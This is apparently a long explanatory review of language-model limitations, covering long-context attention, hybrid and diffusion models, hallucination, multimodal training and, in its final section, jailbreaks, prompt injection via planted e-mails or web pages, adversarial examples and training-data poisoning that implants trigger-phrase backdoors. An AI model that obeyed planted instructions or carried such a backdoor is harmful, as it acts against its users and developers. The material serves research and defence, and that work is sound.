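A model may accept a 100,000-token document and still miss a sentence in it. Mohsin and colleagues give three reasons. Long texts are rare in training, so transformers get little practice with widely separated tokens. The signals that mark each token's position become less distinct over long distances, and attention weights must add up to one, so a relevant token competes with every other token in the input.

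The third effect is easy to calculate. Suppose one token matters and its relevance score is higher than all the others by *s*. Its share of the attention is then

*e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of tokens. With *s* = 5, the token gets 13% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. To get half the attention, it needs a lead of about 6.9 in the shorter text and 11.5 in the longer one. A network can learn to give larger leads, so this is a growing difficulty but not an absolute barrier.

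Recurrent networks avoid this competition, but they have to fit everything into a state of fixed size. When Merrill and colleagues asked their small models for one digit from a list of zeros and ones, the recurrent network got 83% right with 64 digits and 68% with 128. The transformer stayed nearly perfect and the hybrid made no errors. Replacing attention entirely would therefore solve one memory problem but introduce another.

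The comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid shows what a mixture can do at a larger scale. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters and very similar training, so most of the difference between them should come from the layers. Their scores on RULER, a test of finding and using details in long inputs, were:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
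| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, same long-text method | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position signals removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

When both models are adapted to long texts by the same method, the hybrid is 6 points ahead at 64,000 tokens and 3 points behind at 4,000. The larger lead of 14 points also depends on removing the position signals, which the team didn't report doing for Olmo 3. The recurrent layers replaced attention layers that could only reach a few thousand tokens back. The table therefore doesn't show that a hybrid beats a transformer with full attention in every layer, which would need much more compute to run.

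*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines which predictions improved. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 did when the token was part of a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it was part of a function word, such as "the" or "of". The advantage almost vanished on long phrases that had already appeared in the text. In purpose-built tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. These results fit the idea that recurrent layers help a model keep track of a situation, while attention helps it copy and match.

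Olmo Hybrid also learned more from each token of training text, reaching Olmo 3's score on the broad exam MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. Better state tracking may not be the reason, because in smaller experiments Merrill and colleagues saw very similar gains from hybrids without the factor of 2. They accept that another property of the recurrent layers may be responsible.

### Learning after training ends

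A chatbot can repeat a mistake that a user corrected in an earlier conversation, because the correction was part of that conversation's input and didn't change the model's parameters. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) lists long-term memory among the requirements for AGI, by which he means that a system should remember earlier problems and solutions so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. He argues that neural networks in general, not just language models, are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which beat strong players but could at first play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew.

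A recurrent network doesn't solve this problem. Its state changes as it reads, but the software normally starts each new conversation with an empty state, and its parameters don't change. Keeping the state would preserve some information, but the state is small and new text gradually overwrites it.

Developers could instead keep training the model while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many different things, so adjusting them for a new fact can damage old ones. Researchers in continual learning look for ways to limit this damage, such as mixing old examples into the new training or restricting which parameters can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught one model new facts using three methods and measured how much its score fell on a different set of questions. Ordinary training cut the score by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains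 a small set of added parameters, cut it by 71%. Updating only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts cut it by 11%, and the model learned those facts about as well as it did with the other methods.

That model was a transformer with an added memory layer, so a transformer's knowledge doesn't have to be fixed. But remembering a list of facts is easier than improving at a job over several months, which this kind of experiment doesn't test. A system that learns from its users would also need a way to reject false or malicious corrections.

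Most products use a simpler method, saving notes and putting the relevant ones into later prompts. This works well for a user's preferences or a project's history, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The model can still overlook or misread a note.

### Hallucination in other kinds of language model

If attention caused hallucination, models without it should hallucinate less. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, compared transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids on 20 tasks and found no overall advantage for any of them. But the models failed on different tasks. Two of the largest contrasts came from PopQA, which asks for little-known facts, and MemoTrap, a version of the task in which a familiar proverb needs an unfamiliar ending. Higher scores are better on both:

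| Transformer and its counterpart | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon and FalconMamba (recurrent) | 17.5 and 0.7 | 38.9 and 58.8 |
| Gemma2 2B and RecurrentGemma 2B (hybrid) | 13.6 and 7.6 | 42.7 and 53.7 |
| Gemma2 9B and RecurrentGemma 9B (hybrid) | 18.2 and 16.0 | 34.4 and 43.4 |

The models with recurrent layers recalled fewer rare facts but were also less likely to recite the proverb they had memorised. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on the prompt and less on stored knowledge. However, the paired models differ in training as well as design. Also, only exact matches counted as correct on PopQA, so FalconMamba's score of 0.7 may partly reflect how it phrased its answers.

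Guo and Tan came closer to a controlled comparison. Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, began as a copy of the ordinary language model Qwen2.5, so the two started with the same knowledge. Dream was then trained to fill in blanks. On short factual questions, 92.5% of Dream's answers were false, compared with 89.1% of Qwen2.5's. When asked about something that didn't exist, Dream answered as if it did 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for Qwen2.5. LLaDA also did worse than LLaMA-3, a transformer of similar size, but those two had different training data.

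These rates are high partly because the researchers tested models before post-training and had the diffusion models write passages much longer than those they were trained on. Converting Qwen2.5 into Dream may also have damaged some of its knowledge. The results can't show that diffusion makes hallucination worse, but they give no sign that it removes the problem.

Diffusion also introduced new kinds of failure. The versions tested couldn't change a token once they had filled it in, so they had to fit the rest of the passage around any early mistake. In one common failure, a number or a programming term appeared in the middle of an answer, and the model wrote a mathematics or coding lesson around it. Guo and Tan found this in 58% of the faulty Dream outputs they examined and 38% of LLaDA's. Using more steps improved Dream's long answers but made no difference to LLaDA's. In theory, a model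 that works on a whole passage at once could correct its early mistakes, and newer methods that let diffusion models edit earlier tokens might help with such errors.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem implies that hallucination should persist in other architectures, because it doesn't depend on how a model computes its probabilities. Evidence from recurrent and diffusion models is consistent with this, but a better test would compare hallucination in two models with different architectures and nearly the same training text, such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.

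LeCun's proposed alternative changes what a model predicts. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network receives part of a scene and predicts a vector that summarizes the missing part, instead of predicting every pixel or word. It can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and could then help a robot arm plan simple movements. Such a model doesn't write text, so it doesn't make up facts such as birthdays. But to make V-JEPA 2 answer questions about videos, its developers connected it to a language model, which brings back the usual causes of hallucination. V-JEPA 2 is also made of transformer layers, so here too the main change is to the training task.

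### Should researchers build something else?

Dietterich argues that the industry is spending heavily on working around flaws that a different kind of system wouldn't have. He would divide the work among modules, with one for language and others for storing facts, remembering past events, planning, reasoning formally and monitoring the system's own behaviour. Facts would go into a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "KTNV-TV – owner – E. W. Scripps Company". If the station were sold, an editor could change that one entry without retraining. Each entry could also point to its source, and if the graph had no entry for a question, the system could report that.

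He has a precedent in NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that collected such statements from the web between 2010 and 2018. He thinks language models could now do this much better. He also lists gaps in the plan. General rules and continuing processes, such as water filling a container, are hard to write as links between two things. People disagree about what is true, so someone has to decide which sources to trust. Also, if language models extract the facts, their misreadings would enter the graph and then look like verified knowledge.

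The usual reply is that developers can add the missing parts to a transformer. Web search supplies current facts, saved notes serve as a memory, and programs do the arithmetic. In an example from Dietterich's own slides, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a program that checks whether a plan is valid and reports any errors, then let the model try again. GPT-4 did much better on 50 problems it had previously failed.

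Dietterich objects that a language model can still ignore or distort what its tools return. He cites a 2023 study of four AI search engines in which the retrieved documents didn't fully support 48.5% of the engines' sentences. Newer systems are better, but Claude Opus 4.5 still made content errors on HalluHard.

His own design would not entirely avoid this. Its language module could make a mistake when it turns a question into a search of the graph, or when it turns the result into a sentence. Both proposals put a neural network in charge of language and surround it with other software. They differ mainly in how much the network may state without support from that software. A system that could state only what its graph contains would invent far fewer facts, but it couldn't answer many of the open-ended questions that people now ask chatbots.

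The most reliable combinations let a separate program reject the network's output, as the plan checker did. This works whether the network is a transformer, a recurrent network or a diffusion model. But it requires a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and for much everyday work, such as advising a tenant whether a lease is fair, nobody has written one.

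## Does training on images, sound and video from the start remove the flaws?

Training on pictures and sound would change a language model itself, unlike a program that rejects its bad answers. Many researchers have hoped that a model trained this way would make fewer mistakes because it would connect words to the things they describe.

### The grounding argument

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Every entry defines symbols with more symbols, so a reader who knows no Chinese could look up entries forever without learning what any symbol refers to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and argued that at least some symbols have to connect to things through the senses.

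Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from statistical patterns in the text. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

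Text models have since learned more than the thought experiment suggests they could. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the relations between colour words inside text-only models partly matched the relations between colours as people see them. People describe the world in so much detail that a model can learn a good deal about sticks and bears from text. But a model might still learn some things sooner or more reliably from pictures.

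If so, a model trained with pictures should do better than an otherwise identical model trained without them on written questions about space and physical objects. It should also be able to check a claim about a scene against the scene itself. But the argument gives no reason to expect the model to get fewer birthdays wrong, since a photograph doesn't show when someone was born, or to be less sycophantic, since sycophancy probably comes from human ratings.

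### How pictures and sound enter the network

Once the software has cut an image into patches, there are three common designs:

| Design | How the image reaches the main network | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | A separate vision network, the encoder, processes the patches and passes on its results | Developers connect a finished encoder to a finished language model and train them further |
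| Early fusion with patches | One small layer turns each patch directly into a vector | From scratch, on text and images together |
| Early fusion with discrete tokens | An image tokenizer replaces parts of the image with the closest entries from a fixed list, so the picture becomes a string of ID numbers | From scratch, although developers usually train the image tokenizer beforehand |

A late-fusion model can also be native if its developers train all of it from scratch on both text and images. People often contrast the two terms, but "late" refers to where text and images meet in the network, and "native" refers to how developers train it.

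All three designs can lose detail. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allowed at most 1,536 patches per image. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need almost 12,000, so the software would have to shrink it to about 1,450 by 1,090. Letters 20 pixels high would shrink to about 7 pixels. Chameleon, a discrete-token model that Meta released in 2024, represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. Those tokens take up less than 2 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the uncompressed image. Chameleon's developers reported that their tokenizer did poorly at reproducing images with a lot of text.

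Encoders lose detail in a different way. Many were trained to match pictures with captions, so they tend to keep what captions mention and drop the rest. Shengbang Tong and colleagues showed in 2024 that models with such encoders could fail to distinguish two images that look clearly different to a person.

Each slice of a sound recording also becomes a vector, and the software usually samples video as still frames. If it takes fifty frames from an hour of film, that is one every 72 seconds, and the model can't see anything that happens in between.

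Native training therefore changes the model's inputs and part of its training data, but it usually keeps the transformer, next-token prediction and much the same text. Three quarters of the tokens in Wu and colleagues' largest mixture came from ordinary text, and their training program computed the loss only on text tokens. With that loss, a network learns to use a picture only when the picture helps it predict text. Models with discrete image tokens can learn to predict pictures too, but they still predict one token after another. The later training on ratings and rewards can also stay the same.

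Most research on strictly native models uses small ones. Google describes its Gemini models as natively multimodal but doesn't publish enough for outsiders to compare their training with other methods. Most open models that accept images or sound are still language models with added encoders, even when their developers call them "native".

### What the scaling studies measured

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models, most of them with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). They fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text and got very similar results. In the early-fusion models, ten times the parameters halved the part of the loss that depends on model size, and ten times the data cut the part that depends on data to 46% of its previous value. By this measure, adding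 images does not fundamentally change how a model learns.

They also trained early-fusion and late-fusion models from scratch and compared them. With the same compute, the two designs reached about the same loss, though early fusion did slightly better in small models. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about images, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on five tests and the late-fusion model 46.8%. Early fusion did better on reading text in images (28.1% against 25.8%) and slightly worse on one test of reasoning about scenes (65.4% against 65.8%). Differences this small, from one model of each kind, don't establish that either design is better.

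In a separate experiment, closer to the choice most developers face, Shukor and colleagues compared native training with training that started from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The native model needed fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens to catch up on captions, but up to a trillion on plain text and on documents mixing text and images. Native training may therefore take less compute overall, because it doesn't need the earlier 2 trillion tokens. But the experiment measured only loss, so it can't show whether a native model makes different mistakes.

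Wu and colleagues tested whether learning from pictures makes a model worse at language. They trained early-fusion models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, each on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Based on their fitted formulas, a model trained with the largest share of multimodal data would need about 17% more compute to match the text loss of a text-only model. The largest model's average score on 16 text tests was about the same with pictures (46.0%) as without (44.8%).

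Both studies measured loss and accuracy on standard tests. Neither asked a model the same question repeatedly, as Kelly and colleagues did in Humanity's First Exam, or checked whether it says so when it can't make something out. Their results help developers decide how to spend a training budget, but show little about reliability.

Wu and colleagues included one test of false claims, HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about images, some altered to contradict what a model might expect. With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose only from 42.3% in the smallest model to 43.9% in the largest, while the average over 23 image tests rose from 25.9% to 36.6%. But guessing gets about half of such questions right. The models hadn't learned the task at any size, so we can't tell from the flat scores how larger models would do.

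### Do pictures teach a text model about the world?

Adding captioned images to the training data also adds the captions, so any improvement could come from the extra text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at six sizes to separate the two effects. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text in the same order, but one received the images and the other received a meaningless filler vector in place of each image patch.

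The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. The average difference in loss was 0.006%, and scores on 15 general language tests were similar. But the models with pictures did better on some written spatial tasks. In the largest pair, the advantage lasted longest for working out where things are, finding a route and planning a series of moves. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent.

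The results support a narrow version of the grounding argument. Models can apply some of what they learn from pictures to text, particularly when a task requires keeping track of a layout. But the argument would also lead us to expect a clear gain in physical common sense, since that is where the octopus failed.

The earlier study by the same team also fits this. On PIQA, a text-only test of everyday physical knowledge, the largest model scored 78.4% without multimodal training and 77.8% with the most multimodal training. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the scores were 56.1% and 57.9%. On SpatialEval, a test of spatial reasoning, they were 36.0% and 41.4%, but the text-only model had scored 40.3% shortly before the end of its training, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

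Comparing the paired models also shows how much images help a model predict the text around them. Without the images, the loss on that text was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget in the comparison and 8.1% higher at the largest. No model can eliminate all of the loss, so these percentages somewhat understate how much the images help. Even so, most of what a model can predict about a caption or an article evidently comes from the other words.

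This gap is encouraging for native training in one respect, because it grows with compute. By Wu and colleagues' fitted formula, ten times the compute multiplies the gap by about 1.8. Larger models apparently gain more from the same kind of picture. But the formula covers only small models over a 24-fold range of compute, and nobody knows how far the trend continues.

### Describing pictures that aren't there

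A model that can predict most of an answer from the question may not need the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as a scan or a photograph, and gave them to models without the image. The models should have pointed out that it was missing, but versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other leading models described details of it more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those many test programs use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

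The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five types, including chest X-rays and skin photos. Its invented diagnoses were more often diseases than normal findings, and common answers included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If a patient's photo fails to upload, such a model may return a diagnosis instead of an error message.

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six well-known image and video tests, again without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This is partly luck, because one test uses yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two thirds of its score by guessing. But several results were far above chance. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the microscope questions in the MicroVQA test correctly, while guessing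 among the five options would give 20%.

The researchers then trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters for a radiology test, using more than 570,000 of the test's public practice questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The comparison doesn't show that the commercial models ignore X-rays, because they and the radiologists had not necessarily practised on the public questions.

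Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions in 30 subjects, it did better in 23 subjects when nobody mentioned the missing image and better in 5 when told to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two ways of answering, and that acting as though it had an image lets it use patterns it otherwise wouldn't. The instruction to guess may instead have made the model more cautious or less thorough, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

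The researchers suspect that the flaw arises because training rewards a correct answer whether or not the model used the image. Most training examples that mention a picture probably also include one, so a model gets little practice at noticing when one is missing. Native training with the same objective keeps both causes. Google's natively multimodal Gemini models had the flaw too, although the study doesn't compare native models as a group with other models.

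If this explanation is right, developers could train a model on questions with missing images and reward it for asking for the picture. The flaw resembles text models' habit of filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses, but it should be easier to fix because checking whether a file is attached is simpler than checking whether the model has learned someone's birthday.

### Seeing the picture but missing what it shows

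*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what models see when they are given the picture. Its 388 questions, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, need hardly any language or knowledge. About two thirds have no answer options, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, averaged 49.7% over three runs, about 20 points behind the six-year-olds in a small pilot study.

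| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Find the matching shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Complete a flat pattern | 100% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Find the identical figure | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow a line through a tangle | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |

The errors in Humanity's First Exam were mainly visual, even for much newer models, but it used only questions that some model had failed. Chen and colleagues started from what children can do, so their results are less likely to exaggerate the gap. But the models they tested date from late 2025, and later ones may do considerably better.

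Native training may not explain Gemini's lead of about 15 points over the next best model, because Gemini also differs from its competitors in size, data and post-training. Gemini did worse than GPT-5.2 at following lines, and even with native training its vision fell short of a young child's.

The training objective is a plausible explanation. A caption may describe a picture as "a tangle of coloured strings" but will rarely record where each string goes, so training a network only to predict captions does little to teach it to trace the strings. A better encoder or smaller patches might not help much if nothing in the training requires that detail.

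Having to answer in words may be another obstacle. People solve a maze by drawing a path through it, while most models have to describe the route. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions for models that generate images or video, so that they could trace or circle the answer. These models showed promise on some tasks that are hard for models that answer in words, including following lines, but their results weren't reliable. If answering in words is part of the problem, a successor that can draw while it reasons may avoid some of these failures.

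### When one sense misleads another

A model that takes in pictures and sound can make a kind of mistake that a text model can't, such as reporting a bark because it sees a silent dog. Leng, Xing and colleagues tested for such mistakes in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024), using 2,400 yes-or-no questions about whether things were present in 1,200 samples of video, sound and text. They described two causes. Sometimes a model relies too heavily on one source, as when its language habits lead it to expect a yellow banana and it overlooks that the banana is green. It can also learn a spurious link between sources, such as between the sight of a dog and the sound of barking if dogs in the training videos usually bark.

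The second cause arises only when a model learns from both pictures and sound, because it can then link them wrongly. Training on both from the start doesn't remove this cause, since the data contain the same coincidences, such as dogs appearing with the sound of barking. More varied data might remove it, if they included enough videos of silent dogs.

Later results suggest that sound is a particular weakness. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested three open models on questions where the correct answer was always "no" and "yes" meant that the model had reported something absent. They were testing a method for detecting these errors, but we can work out how often the errors occurred. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of wrong answers, and they published that figure for each test:

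| What the model wrongly reported | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| Seeing an object that isn't in a picture | 2% to 8% |
| Seeing something that only the sound suggests | 15% to 31% |
| Hearing something that only the text suggests | 23% to 37% |
| Hearing something that only the video suggests | 40% to 60% |

All three models process images and sound with separate encoders, so the table provides no evidence about strictly native models. The tests also differ in difficulty, but the models were much more likely to invent a sound to match a video than to invent something visible to match a sound.

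The same study tested which input a model follows when its inputs contradict each other. In each of 1,000 cases, a sentence, a picture and a recording had three different subjects, such as an animal, a vehicle and an instrument, and the model had to choose what the example was mainly about. In previous studies, older vision-language models tended to follow text over pictures. Of the ten newer models in this study, eight chose the picture more than half of the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72%, compared with 7% for the text. Two open models leaned slightly towards text, at 52%. No model chose the recording more than about a fifth of the time.

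Models that used to be misled by wrong captions may now be misled by irrelevant pictures. That would be a flaw returning in another form, but the evidence for this is incomplete. None of the three answers in this test was wrong, and many people would also say that an example with a large photo is mainly about the photo. The older models took different tests, so the questions may explain part of the contrast. Native training alone also can't explain the change, because several of the open models that favoured pictures have separate encoders.

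Yan and colleagues did find a link between the source a model follows and its errors. They trained a simple classifier to predict which source a model was about to follow, based on its middle and later layers. When a model wrongly reported an object in a picture, the classifier usually indicated that the model was following the text instead of the picture. Given one wrong and one correct answer, the classifier gave the wrong one the higher risk score 94% of the time on average. On the tests involving sound, this figure ranged from 72% to 89%. These results are correlations, so following the wrong source may not be what causes the errors. But they suggest that a model's internal layers can often be used to detect when its answer comes from the wrong source.

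Extra types of input can also hinder reasoning when they agree with each other. *Compose and Fuse* (2026) tested this by dividing the facts needed for small logic problems among text, images and sound. Adding a source helped when that source alone gave the model a separate way to reach the answer. It often hurt when the source only repeated a fact the model already had, or when the model had to combine facts from different sources.

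According to the paper, the models did badly partly because they had to recognise what each source contained and reason about it in a single step. Their performance recovered when they were asked to write down the facts first and then reason from them. Weakening the attention between sources in the early layers also helped. These failures seem easier to correct than misreading a picture, because the models recognised the individual facts well enough when they worked in two steps.

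### Progress from one generation to the next

Some visual errors have become much rarer. In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE, a test of whether models can tell if a particular object is in a picture. LLaVA, an early open model made by adding an encoder to a language model, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although the right answer was "no" half of the time. The three open models in Yan and colleagues' study wrongly answered "yes" to only 2% to 8% of the POPE questions they were given. The study used a slightly different question format, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. All of these models use encoders, so late fusion has not prevented rapid improvement.

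For native models, the best comparison comes from Asadi and colleagues' own counts, which include two generations of Gemini. The percentages without images follow from the number of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without and with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without and with images |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 50% and 68% | 45% and 81% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 49% and 66% | 38% and 78% |
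| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 45% and 64% | 32% and 69% |

Images added 17 to 19 percentage points to the older model's scores and 36 to 40 to Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro either got more out of the images or declined to answer more often when they were missing, and both would be improvements. On the medical and microscope tests, the images added slightly more points than Gemini 3 Pro scored without them, which contradicts the paper's general claim that every model on every test scored more without images than the images added.

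The researchers also compared the models on only the questions that none had answered correctly without images. On these, the newer Gemini's lead shrank to 5 points on MMMU-Pro and 1 point on MicroVQA, but was still 13 points on the medical test. This selection also removes questions that a model got right by luck, and keeps those where the wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15% on the remaining microscope questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing. The low scores therefore understate how well the models can use images, but the comparison is still useful.

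Google describes both Gemini models as natively multimodal, so a switch to native training can't explain the difference between them. Not every error has declined, either. Asadi and colleagues report that some newer models are more likely than their predecessors to describe images that weren't provided.

Developers can also correct this flaw with a program outside the model. The program asks the model each question twice, with and without the image, and rejects the answer if removing the image makes no difference. In a companion study on heart images, Asadi and colleagues report that a system with checks of this kind stopped describing missing images altogether and remained as accurate as before. The check works for any model design but requires a second run. It won't catch a model that follows the wrong line through a tangle, because that answer does depend on the image.

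## Are more capable models harder to mislead with hostile input?

Unlike the tangles and shadows in BabyVision, hostile inputs are designed to fool a particular model, and attackers can keep trying until something works. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material, such as an e-mail or a web page, that the model will read for somebody else.

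A more capable model might be better at recognising such tricks, but it might also be better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

### Small changes and a shared channel

One cause of the problem is that a small change to the input can produce a large change in a network's output. A very simple network might score an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has the same size *w* and each value changes by a tiny amount *ε*. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 388*εw* (388 is approximately the square root of 150,528). If they all push the score the same way, it moves by 150,528*εw*.

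Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to label a photo of a panda as a gibbon by changing the photo too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have found related weaknesses in speech recognition and even in Go programs that play better than any human. The tokens in a language model's prompt can't change by tiny amounts, but there are so many possible prompts that training covers almost none of them.

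Progress in making models harder to mislead with hostile input has been slow. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

The other cause is specific to systems that take instructions in words. Databases once had a similar weakness, because a visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Engineers largely fixed this by sending the website's own command separately from the visitor's text. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail all reach it as tokens in one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some of them priority, but the training only makes the model tend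 to do so, and nothing in the network enforces it. A model that can't be confused by strange wording might therefore still follow a plainly worded instruction in an e-mail.

### Size and training against attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models from two families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an e-mail is spam. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count.

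Larger models were harder to mislead on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, one automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words.

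Robustness rose steadily with size in only one test, which measured whether models would keep refusing harmful requests. Those models had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learned more from it, since they also needed fewer examples in adversarial training, the standard defence. Ordinary training lowers the average penalty on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst penalty that an attacker could cause:

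minimise the average of max *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*), with the maximum taken over every *t* in *T*

Here *f* is the model, *x* the input, *y* the right answer, *L* the penalty and *T* the set of changes the attacker may make. The developer has to choose *T* in advance but, as Zaremba and colleagues point out, nobody can list every attack someone might invent.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power attackers and defenders need. The amount an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate grew roughly as a power of the amount the defender used for adversarial training, with an exponent below 1 at every model size. If the exponent were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much computing power would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. However, larger models took more computing power to attack in the first place. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough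 model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. That forecast goes far beyond the models in the study, and sorting e-mails, as those models did, is much simpler than acting on them.

### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers didn't train the models against the attacks. In many tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning got longer.

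But in the arithmetic tasks, the prompt marked where the hostile text began and ended and told the model to ignore it, so the model didn't have to work out which text to trust. Zaremba and colleagues list the ability to tell instructions from data as a separate requirement for safety, and say that their work doesn't address it. Longer reasoning also helped against instructions planted in web pages, but those instructions tried to make the model print one irrelevant word, which should be easier to spot than a plausible change to the user's task.

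Longer reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, since more thinking may not produce a definite answer from a vague rule. Attackers could often phrase a forbidden request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the policy.

Later studies also found that extra reasoning can make models more robust under some conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found improvements in smaller open models, but more reasoning consistently made models less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, so it is a poor substitute for training. The networking company Cisco, which sells security products, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Turning on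 reasoning cut the attacks' success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

### Planted training documents

An attacker can also target a model before it is trained by publishing documents that developers may later collect as training data. These documents can create a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so they can easily miss the backdoor.

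In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The backdoor made a model write gibberish, which is easy to measure. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no better protected. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

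The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage for every model, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model and over 300,000 for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would be much harder to plant unnoticed. Developers therefore can't count on more clean text to dilute the planted documents. Larger datasets may even make the attack easier, because they draw on more pages where someone could plant a document.

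Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Howe and colleagues saw this in adversarial training, where it helped the defender.

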